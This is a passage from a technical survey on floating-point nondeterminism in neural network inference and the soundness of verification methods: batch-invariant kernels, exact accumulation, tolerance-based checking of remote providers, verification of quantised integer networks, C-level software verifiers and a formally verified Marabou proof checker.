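Float32 made the results much more stable, but not always identical. On MATH500, the first model's answers still varied in length by about 139 tokens. Yuan and colleagues offer LayerCast, a program that stores weights in 16 bits to save memory but does all its arithmetic in float32.

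### Why batch size matters

Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to the timing of parallel threads. Some kernels use atomic adds, which let each thread add its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Kernels for generating text normally don't use atomic adds, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits each time.

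According to the lab, the main cause is changing batch size. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole dot products on its own. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the library splits each dot product among several cores and then adds their partial sums. Users can't control how busy the server is, so someone who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers.

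In the lab's demonstration, a program multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. The terms of each dot product were up to a million in size, and their absolute values added up to about two billion. The difference was less than a millionth of that sum, well within the usual error bound.

Using greedy decoding, the lab then asked a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true.

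Yuan and colleagues changed batch sizes and hardware rather than repeating identical runs, so their measurements are compatible with either explanation. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) supports the lab on atomic adds, calling them uncommon in language-model inference. It traces one kernel's changing results to a line of code that computes the number of splits from the batch size.

Some models' outputs also depend on the batch for reasons other than rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, so a token may go to a different expert when other users' tokens are also routed to the same one. The output for one user's prompt then depends on the other prompts in the batch, even in exact real arithmetic.

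### What an unknown order does to a proof

To include the environment in the problem, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity ask whether a property P holds for every output that the deployed program can produce:

for every x in the region and every y in r(x; θ, E), y satisfies P.

As before, r(x; θ, E) is the set of outputs that are possible in environment E.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis is sound for the deployed program if the verifier knows its expression tree and follows it. The reason is visible in a single addition. Suppose the program's two numbers a and b lie in the intervals [a₁, a₂] and [b₁, b₂]. Then

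down(a₁ + b₁) ≤ nearest(a + b) ≤ up(a₂ + b₂),

where the three functions round down, to nearest and up. The computed sum therefore stays inside the new interval, and the same argument applies at every later step. As in GPUPoly, the intervals must use the program's own number format.

They also prove that the method can fail when the verifier doesn't know the tree. An example is the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 in float64, where numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart.

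| Order | Program's result | Interval in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |

Each interval contains the result next to it. But if the verifier adds the small numbers first and the program starts with 2^53, the program returns 2^53, which lies outside the verifier's interval. The verifier would then wrongly certify that the output always exceeds 2^53 + 1. Its interval does contain the exact real-arithmetic sum, and outward rounding can't widen it because neither of the verifier's additions has any rounding error.

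In their experiments, all ten verifier configurations missed some behaviour that appeared only in other environments.

Trying every order is impractical for long sums. There are 1·3·5·…·(2n − 3) ways to group n terms, not counting swaps of the two sides of an addition. This gives 3 ways for three terms, about 34 million for ten and about 8 × 10^21 for twenty. Szász and colleagues argue that soundness is significantly harder to achieve computationally for deployed networks than for the theoretical model.

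### A bound for every order

A verifier can avoid the search by using the classical dot-product bound, which holds for every order. For the three terms above, it limits the error to

γ_2·(1 + 1 + 2^53) ≈ 2u·2^53 = 2,

with u = 2^-53. The resulting interval runs from just below 2^53 to just above 2^53 + 4 and contains the result of every grouping. The counterexample therefore defeats verifiers that trust an interval from one order, but not those that add this allowance to each dot product.

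Allowing for an unknown order of additions widens the bounds. In a balanced tree, each of 3,072 terms goes through at most 12 additions and one multiplication, so a verifier can use about 13u if the tree is specified. Otherwise it must use about 3,072u, 236 times as much. The wider bounds can reduce the number of inputs certified, as they did for CIFAR-10 in Murray's tests.

A bound that holds for every order of operations may not hold in every environment. A bound calculated for float32 doesn't cover the same weights in bfloat16, where the unit roundoff u is 65,536 times larger. If a program replaces tiny results with zero, the bound needs a larger absolute error term. Winograd convolution uses different multiplications and additions from an ordinary dot product, so a bound that only covers reorderings of the dot product doesn't apply to it.

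Tensor cores are units in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small matrices in one instruction. For 16-bit inputs, Yang, Deng and colleagues assume that one instruction adds a fixed number of products to the running total exactly and then rounds once, and their measurements are consistent with this. If so, the order of the products within an instruction doesn't affect the result, and each term is rounded fewer times than the classical bound allows for.

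*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) models three generations of tensor cores and also finds that the order of terms in a multi-term sum doesn't affect the result. But unlike standard floating-point operations, these units don't normalise intermediate sums by shifting the leading digit back into place after each addition. A unit that drops low-order digits while lining up its terms would need its own error bound. If a unit rounds in a fixed direction instead of to nearest, the relative error per operation can double, so Murray replaces u with 2u.

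The Szeged group has announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of operations. Szász (2026), in the February slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, claims that only these two can bound the behaviours that the other tools missed. He says the work is being prepared for publication, but no paper on it appears to have come out by early October 2026, so nobody outside the group can yet judge how tight the bounds are or how fast the verifiers run.

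### Finding out which order a program uses

If a verifier had the program's expression tree, interval analysis would be sound again, and often much tighter. Libraries seldom document the tree, but it affects the results in ways that can be detected. For instance, the three groupings of 2^24 + 1 + 1 + 1 give three different numbers, so the output shows which one a program used.

FPRev is a tool that infers the order of additions from compiled programs. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) recommends it for automating part of the work of reconstructing the tree that represents this order. The paper's own case study manually reconstructed the tree for the sum function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, and checked it bit for bit. The result applies to one version of NumPy on one Apple processor.

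Yang, Deng and colleagues did the same for matrix multiplication in the closed-source library cuBLAS. They inferred the order of operations from measurements of running kernels and numerical tests, then wrote kernels that follow that order. These kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three NVIDIA GPU models, except where the researchers had found a logical bug in cuBLAS.

They also built programs that compare two compiled kernels and prove that both will return the same bits. These checkers are sound but not complete, so they sometimes fail to recognise that two summation or normalisation kernels are equivalent. An engineer can use such a checker to search for the fastest kernel among those proven to match a verified one.

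### Fixing the order

Another option is to fix the order of additions in advance. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant versions of the three operations in a transformer that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention and RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its root mean square.

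For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, even when another would be faster. Attention is harder because it has to process long texts in pieces to keep the GPU busy. A common method divides the text evenly among the available cores, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250, or two pieces of 500 when the server is busier, which changes the grouping. The lab instead fixes the size of each piece. With pieces of 256 tokens, for example, the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

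With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than with cuBLAS. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support for the method in SGLang, a popular inference engine, less than two weeks after the lab's post. According to Yang, Deng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4's developers had made its whole training system deterministic and batch-invariant by 2026. The developers replaced cuBLAS with their own library, which reportedly matches or beats the usual split method in most major cases.

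Reinforcement learning is one reason for this interest. During training, one program generates answers and another calculates the weight updates. If they round differently, they are in effect using two slightly different models. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. It ran smoothly with the correction, and also without it once both programs produced identical bits.

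Several groups have since tried to reduce the slowdown from batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant attention added 13.97 milliseconds of delay, and each of four groups of matrix products added between 8.61 and 19.16 milliseconds. Most standard kernels are already position-invariant, meaning a row's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore pads batches to a fixed size and keeps these faster kernels.

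*LLM-42* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary. Each token position only needs the same grouping across repeats of a request, and different positions can use different groupings.

Deterministic kernels alone do not guarantee deterministic inference, because the surrounding software decides what inputs they receive. It may split a prompt into pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or use a faster method to guess several tokens at once. *Vosti* (2026) therefore specifies determinism for the scheduler, the stored results and the kernels together.

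Guarantees of this kind also hold only for particular hardware and software. The lab's kernels may give different results on another GPU or with another version of PyTorch. Intel guarantees bitwise identical results from its mathematics library only if the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads all stay the same. It warns that fixing the instructions can more than halve the speed.

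### Reproducible results can still be wrong

Fixing the order of operations makes rounding errors repeatable but not smaller. A program that adds 2^24, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right always returns 2^24, and one that adds them in pairs always returns 2^24 + 2, although the true sum is 2^24 + 3. Repeated runs of either program would therefore not reveal the error. The bug in cuBLAS was equally repeatable.

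*CertiSum* (2026) describes exact accumulation, a remedy that does improve accuracy. The program adds all the terms in a register wide enough to hold every digit and rounds only once, at the end. The exact sum doesn't depend on the order, so the rounded result doesn't either, and here it is 2^24 + 4 for every grouping. Different machines then get the same result even if they split the work differently, provided they start with the same terms and use the same final rounding.

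Float32 products are multiples of 2^-298 with magnitudes below 2^256, so the register needs 554 bits to hold a dot product exactly, plus a few for carries. For float64, designers use 4,288 bits. Another method splits the inputs into small integers and multiplies those exactly. Yang, Deng and colleagues estimate that either approach takes several times the work of ordinary arithmetic.

Even with exact accumulation, the program doesn't compute the real-arithmetic network, because it still rounds each dot product and passes the rounded number to the next layer. Exact accumulation also can't correct a mistake that comes from the weights.

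### Accepting results within a tolerance

A customer who pays a remote provider to run a neural network may want to check that the provider ran the agreed network and not a cheaper substitute. If both sides could reproduce the same bits, the customer could rerun the calculation and compare the results. *DiFR* points out that real providers use different GPUs, kernels and inference software, so an honest provider's results may differ slightly from the customer's.

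*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) accepts such differences up to a limit for each operator, meaning a single step such as a matrix product or a softmax. Adding up worst-case errors over the whole network would give a limit too large to be useful, so TAO narrows any disagreement down to one operator and checks only that.

Before anyone uses the network, its owner publishes short cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and of the list of operators. These let anyone check later that a weight or operator belongs to the agreed network. The provider then runs the network and posts a fingerprint of the input and output. The result becomes final if no one challenges it before a deadline.

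A challenger reruns the network and objects if the outputs differ by too much. The provider divides the calculation into N parts and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the limit, which implies agreement on everything before it. The two sides repeat this process within that part. With 1,000 operators and N = 10, three rounds are enough to isolate a single operator whose inputs both sides accept.

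TAO can check that operator in two ways. The first uses a worst-case rounding bound, which takes little computation and never rejects an honest result if the hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard and rounds to nearest. The second uses a tighter limit based on measured differences between GPUs. A small committee recomputes the operator and votes on whether the provider's result is within this limit.

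Yao and colleagues tested four networks, including an eight-billion-parameter language model, on four types of GPU. For transformers, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. The team simulated dishonest providers who made changes small enough to pass the checks. Up to 2.4% of these attacks on the language model succeeded with the worst-case bounds alone, but with the measured limits, none did and TAO rejected no honest result. When nobody challenges a result, TAO adds about 0.3% to the running time.

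The measured limits are statistical and don't prove anything about hardware outside the calibration, so a new type of GPU might need new measurements. TAO also relies on an honest majority in the committee and on challengers with about as much computing power as the provider, and it works best when the weights are public. An accepted answer can still be wrong. If the agreed network labels a cat as a dog, an honest provider will return "dog", and TAO will accept it.

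## Integer networks and verification of program code

The order of additions can affect a floating-point sum because each addition may round. Order doesn't affect integer sums as long as they fit in the register that holds them. Many networks in phones, cars and small devices already compute with 8-bit integers, which take less memory and power. Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, for example, was built to run such networks, according to Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. A verifier can reason about the exact bits such a network's program computes, which is as close as neural networks come to the guarantee of a geometry library.

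### From real numbers to 8-bit integers

Quantisation replaces the real numbers in a network with integers from a small range. For a chosen scale s, a real number x becomes

x_q = clip(round(x/s)),

where clip moves any result outside the range to the nearest end of it. Multiplying x_q by s recovers x approximately. With s = 0.1 and a range from 0 to 255, the number 3.75 becomes 38, which stands for 3.8. This rounding error is never more than s/2. Clipping errors have no such limit: 30 becomes 255, which stands for 25.5.

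Take a neuron with weights 0.9 and −0.4 and inputs 0.8 and 0.5. Its exact dot product is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. If the inputs use the range 0 to 255 with a scale of 1/255, they become 204 and 128. If the weights use the range −128 to 127 with a scale of 1/127, they become 114 and −51. The program then computes

204·114 + 128·(−51) = 23,256 − 6,528 = 16,728.

The accumulator, the register that holds this sum, stores it in units of 1/255 × 1/127, so 16,728 represents about 0.5165. To convert the result to an 8-bit number with a scale of 1/255, the program divides by 127 and rounds to 132, which represents about 0.5176. ReLU and clipping then change negative results to 0 and results above 255 to 255. In the arithmetic that Henzinger and colleagues study, the divisor is a power of two, so the program divides by dropping the last few binary digits.

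### How many products fit

One product of an 8-bit input and an 8-bit weight lies between −128·255 = −32,640 and 127·255 = 32,385. A 32-bit accumulator holds whole numbers from −2^31 to 2^31 − 1. A sum of n products therefore always fits if

n·32,640 ≤ 2^31,

which allows up to 65,793 inputs per neuron. With that many, the lowest possible sum is −2,147,483,520, only 128 above the limit, so one more input could cause an overflow. A bias would need some of the range too. A neuron with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image uses less than 5% of the range, but a 16-bit accumulator is only certain to hold a single product.

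Within these limits every partial sum is exact, so all groupings return the same bits. The number of threads, the batch size and the type of GPU no longer affect the sum.

If a sum can overflow, the result depends on how the hardware handles overflow. Suppose an 8-bit accumulator, with a range from −128 to 127, adds 100, 100 and −100. Some hardware wraps around from one end of the range to the other. The first two numbers then give −56, and adding −100 wraps around again to 100, the right answer. Other hardware saturates, meaning it stops at the end of the range. It returns 27 if it adds the two positive numbers first and 100 if it starts with 100 − 100.

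An integer program that can't overflow defines a single mathematical function, including its rounding and clipping, and every correct machine computes that function. Some networks called 8-bit lack this guarantee because their programs still add biases or rescale results in floating point.

### Why a proof may not survive quantisation

The integer program computes a different function from the original network. A ReLU neuron computes a function with two linear pieces, while its 8-bit version computes a step function with up to 256 levels.

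In real arithmetic, the two-input network scores A higher than B by at least 0.002 whenever x1 is 1 and x2 lies between 0.001 and 1. The float32 program also scores A strictly higher for all these inputs. With 8-bit inputs and a scale of 1/255, however, 0.001 becomes 0, so both logits are equal and A no longer scores higher.

In principle, a verifier could allow for quantisation by adding an error bound, as Murray does for float32. But half of a 1/255 quantisation step is about 33,000 times the unit roundoff of float32, so the bound would use up far more of the margins. Henzinger and colleagues also describe an earlier network that satisfies or violates the same specification depending on the number of bits, and similar discrepancies in networks used in practice. They conclude that a proof about the real-valued or float32 version of a network gives no formal guarantee about the integer version.

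### Turning the arithmetic into logic

Bit-precise verification represents each integer as a bit-vector, a fixed-length list of true-or-false variables. Addition becomes logical rules on these variables. When two bits and a carry are added, the result bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Multiplication by a fixed weight is a sum of shifted copies of the input, such as 5x = 4x + x. Dropping binary digits and clipping are also easy to express.

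The verifier adds the conditions on the input and the negation of the property, then uses a solver to check whether any assignment of bits satisfies all the constraints. If one does, it is a real counterexample that the program can run, with whole-number grey levels rather than values like 100.3. If none does, the property holds for the integer program.

These formulas get long quickly. If a neuron has 784 inputs and the average weight has four binary digits equal to 1, its dot product takes more than 3,000 additions of numbers up to 26 bits long. Linear programming also stops being useful to the solver, because it works well on functions with two linear pieces but badly on functions with many steps.

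Henzinger and colleagues shorten the formulas by first identifying variables that have only one possible value, then giving each remaining number only as many bits as it needs, and finally merging computations that repeat the same bits. These changes made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than with existing tools. An earlier method gained speed by reordering the sums inside the network, which is safe here because integer sums don't depend on their order.

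### How hard the problem is

Checking a real-valued ReLU network against linear constraints is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues prove that checking a quantised network is PSPACE-hard when the specifications are bit-vector formulas. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that some of these problems lie outside NP, which would make the quantised case harder than the real-valued one, but nobody has proved it.

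The proof starts from logical formulas such as "for every x1 there is an x2 such that …". The right x2 may depend on x1, so a solution needs a table that gives a value for every case. With k "for every" variables, the table can have 2^k entries, and the construction stores it in numbers that are 2^k bits wide. The query stays short because it only states the width, and 2^k takes k + 1 digits in binary. For k = 100, each number would have 2^100 bits, more than any computer could store.

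Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, point out that this result is often misread as showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete, when it is only a lower bound. They also prove that at a fixed precision, such as 8 bits, verification is NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector specifications. It is in NP because a counterexample with 784 inputs takes up 784 bytes, and a single run of the program confirms it.

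Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the quantised networks, since the specifications alone can be solved in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specification language, which can express conditions such as "the output is an even number". Their result for fixed precision suggests that the enormous bit-widths matter at least as much, because without them a bit-vector specification no longer makes the problem harder in this sense. The theory therefore gives little reason to think that 8-bit networks are fundamentally harder to verify than real-valued ones, although current tools handle the 8-bit ones less well.

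### Guaranteeing the original network's class

Engineers may also want the quantised network to choose the same class as the network they trained. One approach, used in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023), is to bound the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over a set of inputs. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) instead presents a method for finding the lowest precision that preserves the top-scoring class, even if the scores change.

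Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, allow the quantised network to disagree sometimes with the floating-point network but detect when it might. In their example, if the second input is 0, class 1 scores ReLU(0.9·x1 − 0.63) and class 2 scores 0.01. At x1 = 0.7, class 1 scores exactly 0 and class 2 wins. A 4-bit version with a scale of 1/15 stores 0.7 as the integer 11 and 0.9 as 14. The first score is then 154/225 − 0.63, or about 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, and class 1 wins.

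Their program, CoMPAQt, computes a threshold d_c for each class c, which is the largest margin with which the quantised network ever chooses c when the original network chooses another class. If the quantised network chooses c with a margin above d_c, the original network must also choose c. Otherwise the program tries again with 12 bits instead of 8, then with 16, and finally uses the original network. This works like a floating-point filter, except that the last resort is the trained network instead of exact arithmetic.

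To find d_c, CoMPAQt encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program that covers every possible input. Encoding an 8-bit staircase exactly would take ten binary variables per neuron, compared with one for an ordinary ReLU. CoMPAQt instead replaces the staircase with a band s/2 above and below the line, which needs at most two per neuron. It also limits how much each neuron can differ from its counterpart in the other network. The resulting thresholds may be too high, but this only causes unnecessary retries.

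The researchers tested small networks that predict income (Adult), predict loan default (Credit) or read MNIST digits. The table shows how often the 8-bit network agreed with the original, and how often the threshold could guarantee agreement.

| Network | Agreement at 8 bits | Guaranteed at 8 bits | Guaranteed at 12 bits | Guaranteed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, two layers of 50 neurons | 98.69% | 64.05% | 96.27% | 99.67% |
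| Credit, two layers of 50 neurons | 99.82% | 80.75% | 99.04% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, two layers of 50 neurons | 98.66% | 13.95% | 90.98% | 99.42% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.03% | 15.0% | 94.86% | 99.62% |

On MNIST, most retries from 8 bits were unnecessary, and starting at 12 bits took less computation overall. Averaged over all the networks, starting at 8 bits reduced the computation for multiplication by a factor of 4.27 compared with always running the original, and starting at 12 bits reduced it by a factor of 3.62. These estimates assume that this computation grows with the square of the number of bits, and they don't include the memory needed to store several versions of the network.

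On ACAS Xu, an 8-bit network could produce flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the original network, while the corrected system followed the original's paths.

For devices that can't store the higher-precision versions, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer an ensemble of low-precision networks, each trained from a different random start. If the first network's confidence is below its threshold, the program runs the next. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because when the second network passes its threshold, its answer matches that of the network it was quantised from, and that answer may differ from the first network's.

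The main method also has limits. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define the original network over real numbers, and their quantised networks perform additions in float32, so their guarantee of 100% agreement does not cover float32 rounding. The solver's time limit for the main calculation was an hour and a half on 32 cores, even though the fully connected networks have only 100 hidden neurons.

### SoftSign in float32

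For a network that stays in floating point, another option is to verify its source code. A software verifier takes a program, usually in C, and tries to prove that it can never reach a marked error statement. It works with the program's actual number types and order of operations, so it can find faults that an analysis using real-number arithmetic would miss.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with a single activation function,

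SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In real arithmetic, increasing x always increases SoftSign(x). In float32, SoftSign(15) is exactly 0.9375, but at the slightly larger input 15 + 3·2^-20 it falls to about 0.93749994.

The error comes from rounding in the denominator. Float32 numbers are 2^-20 apart just below 16 and 2^-19 apart just above it. The sum 16 + 3·2^-20 therefore falls halfway between two float32 numbers, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it up to 16 + 4·2^-20. The denominator has then grown too much relative to the numerator, so the quotient drops below 0.9375 and rounds to the next float32 number down.

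The drop is only 2^-24, but it means a proof of monotonicity doesn't hold for the program. The float32 version of the two-input network stayed monotone because rounding a single sum never reverses the order of two results. Rounding can reverse the order of two quotients, though, when the numerator and denominator both rise.

### Testing software verifiers on C programs

Manino and colleagues collected 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The stated property holds in 450 of them and fails in the other 462. They knew the right answer for most programs in advance, because they had either built it in or tried every float32 input. They ran eight verifiers in the versions that entered a 2024 software verification competition, with 15 minutes of processor time per program.

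| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. PeSCo made the most serious errors, reporting ten faulty programs as safe. All the researchers also work on ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified and published their data.

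Network size was the main obstacle. Among networks that encode logic puzzles, ESBMC solved none with more than eight inputs. Another 296 programs used control networks from VNN-COMP, whose layers have 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these programs, and no other tool solved any. No tool solved any of the 35 programs with networks that estimate probability densities. By comparison, verifiers that assume real arithmetic can handle some networks with millions of parameters.

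Many false alarms came from functions such as the exponential, whose code is in the C mathematics library rather than the program. CBMC often lets such a function return any number, or any number in a plausible range, and then reports a bug that can't occur. When Manino and colleagues included the code of one such library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the tools then had more code to analyse, and CBMC solved 17 fewer programs correctly.

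Even C source code doesn't fully determine the result of a floating-point computation, because the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of addition, multiplication and the library functions to each implementation. The C23 standard brings the library closer to IEEE 754.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the programs but gave wrong answers for ten others, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

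### What an ONNX file leaves open

An ONNX file does not specify the order of additions, so Manino and colleagues converted VNN-COMP networks into C programs with a tool that picks one order. They reran the known counterexamples for 208 properties that the VNN-COMP tools had refuted. For two of them, no known counterexample violated the property in the C program. Proofs are harder to recheck because no single run can confirm that a property still holds for every input, so the researchers had to accept the VNN-COMP proofs without checking them.

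Cordeiro and colleagues treat this gap between the verified model and its implementation as a problem for programming-language research. The gap matters because even a fast proof is of limited use if it is unclear which program it covers. They argue that the field has concentrated on faster verification algorithms and treated language support as secondary.

ONNX's operator set also keeps changing. By 2023, it had gone through 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates, according to *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023). Roy and colleagues therefore designed VNN-LIB 2.0 so that a new ONNX release doesn't require a new version of the query language.

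*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) notes that ONNX defines its operators mathematically but that some definitions lack critical details. The SONNX working group is refining the definitions for safety-related uses.

A precise definition is much easier to write for integer arithmetic than for floating point. The formula, the accumulator width and the overflow rule determine every bit of an integer matrix product. For a float32 matrix product, the definition must also specify the order of additions and the use of fused operations, or describe the set of results it permits.

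### Robust networks exist

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding doesn't, in principle, prevent floating-point networks from being provably robust. It proves that, for any target function and most common activations, some floating-point network matches the function so well that interval analysis of the network also gives nearly the right range of outputs. So for every ideal robust classifier on floating-point inputs, some network makes exactly the same predictions and can be proved robust.

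This works even with the identity activation, which leaves every number unchanged. In real arithmetic, such a network could only compute a linear function plus a constant, but rounding can produce steps. In float32, (x + 2^24) − 2^24 returns 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and 2 when x is between 1 and 3, because the numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart. A network can combine many such steps into other functions.

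The theorem doesn't certify any existing network. A trained network has fixed weights and may have counterexamples everywhere, even though a robust network for the same task exists. Building the robust network would require starting from a definition of the ideal classifier, and nobody has one for photographs of stop signs.

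## Checking the verifier

When a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on it and see whether the property fails. A claimed proof can't be tested this way, and VNN-COMP accepts it unless another tool refutes it. But a verifier is a large program that may contain bugs, and it usually calculates in rounded arithmetic. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) showed that a solver's numerical errors can make a verifier described as complete give wrong results.

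Engineers could try to prove the verifier itself correct, but verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, according to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes such a proof as close to infeasible for a mature neural network verifier. The usual alternative is to check each answer instead of the program that produced it.

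### Answers that come with evidence

The LEDA library uses certifying algorithms, which return each answer together with evidence that a much simpler program can check.

A graph is a set of points with edges between some of them. An algorithm can decide whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the algorithm returns the colouring, and the checker looks at each edge once. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of edges, which proves this because two colours can't alternate around such a loop. A bug in the algorithm may produce evidence that the checker rejects, but it can't make a correct checker accept a wrong answer.

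The checker is also short enough to verify. Mehlhorn and three co-authors combined the two ideas in *Verification of Certifying Computations* (2011), which Tobler and colleagues cite as an influence.

For neural networks, the hard part is to provide evidence that a property holds for every input in a region.

### Farkas certificates

Marabou is a verifier for networks with ReLU and similar activations. It splits a query into cases by the signs of unstable neurons, as in branch and bound, until a linear solver can rule out each case. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to return a proof along with its verdict.

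The proof relies on Farkas' lemma, a result about linear constraints. Each constraint can be written as an expression that must be at least zero. If multiplying these expressions by non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a negative constant, then no input satisfies all the constraints, because a sum of non-negative numbers can't be negative. The lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

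The two-input network provides a small example. At ε = 0.45 around (1, 0.5), x1 is at least 0.55 and x2 is between 0.05 and 0.95. When x1 ≥ x2, the margin is 2·x2, and a counterexample would need a margin of zero or less. It would therefore have to satisfy

−2·x2 ≥ 0 and x2 − 0.05 ≥ 0.

With multipliers 1 and 2, the sum is

−2·x2 + 2·(x2 − 0.05) = −0.1,

so there is no counterexample in this case. When x1 ≤ x2, the margin is x1 + x2. The constraints are then −x1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 − 0.55 ≥ 0 and x2 − 0.05 ≥ 0, and with all three multipliers equal to 1 they add up to −0.6.

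Marabou arranges such results in a proof tree. Here the tree has one split, on the sign of x1 − x2, and two leaves that hold the multipliers. A checker confirms that the split belongs to a ReLU in the query and that its two cases cover every possibility, then does the arithmetic at the leaves. It doesn't need a linear solver or the rules Marabou used to choose the split. But the tree has a leaf for every case Marabou had to rule out, so a hard query can produce a very large proof.

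As with geometric predicates, the multipliers can be approximate as long as the sign of the final sum is certain. Suppose rounding had turned the 2 into 2.001. The sum would then be 0.001·x2 − 0.10005, which is at most −0.0991 because x2 is at most 0.95.

Marabou's file format makes this kind of repair automatic. It stores the network as a list of linear equations, with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. Each ReLU has a variable for its input, one for its output and one for the difference between them. Fixing the difference at zero makes the neuron active, and fixing the output at zero makes it inactive, so a split changes only the limits. A leaf then needs only one multiplier per equation, and the checker works out the multipliers for the limits itself.

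### The Imandra checker

Marabou already had a proof checker in C++, but it used floating point and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and interactive theorem prover in which people state theorems and guide the proofs while the software checks every step. The new checker computes with exact numbers of any length, and the code that runs is the same code that the theorem describes.

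The theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, the query has no solution. At a leaf, this holds because valid multipliers and a solution can't both exist, which is the easy half of Farkas' lemma. The other half, that multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, affects only whether Marabou can always produce a proof. For each split, Desmartin and colleagues prove that any solution of the original query satisfies at least one of the two cases. Induction then extends the result from the leaves to the whole tree.

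They tested the checker on two sets of queries for small networks. The times are averages per query.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Proofs checked | Marabou finds the proof | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The verified checker took more than four times as long as Marabou, although checking a proof is usually much faster than searching for one. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and the use of plain lists for vectors that are mostly zeros slow it down, but they haven't measured how much each contributes. They left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes, 17 from the first set and 33 from the second.

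The theorem doesn't yet cover everything Marabou does. To handle larger networks, Marabou tightens its limits with rules about ReLU, such as the rule that if a neuron's output is at least 0.3, its input must be too. The Imandra checker includes these rules, but they haven't been proved sound, and Desmartin and colleagues switched them off in Marabou for the experiments. Marabou also doesn't produce proofs for smooth activations such as tanh.

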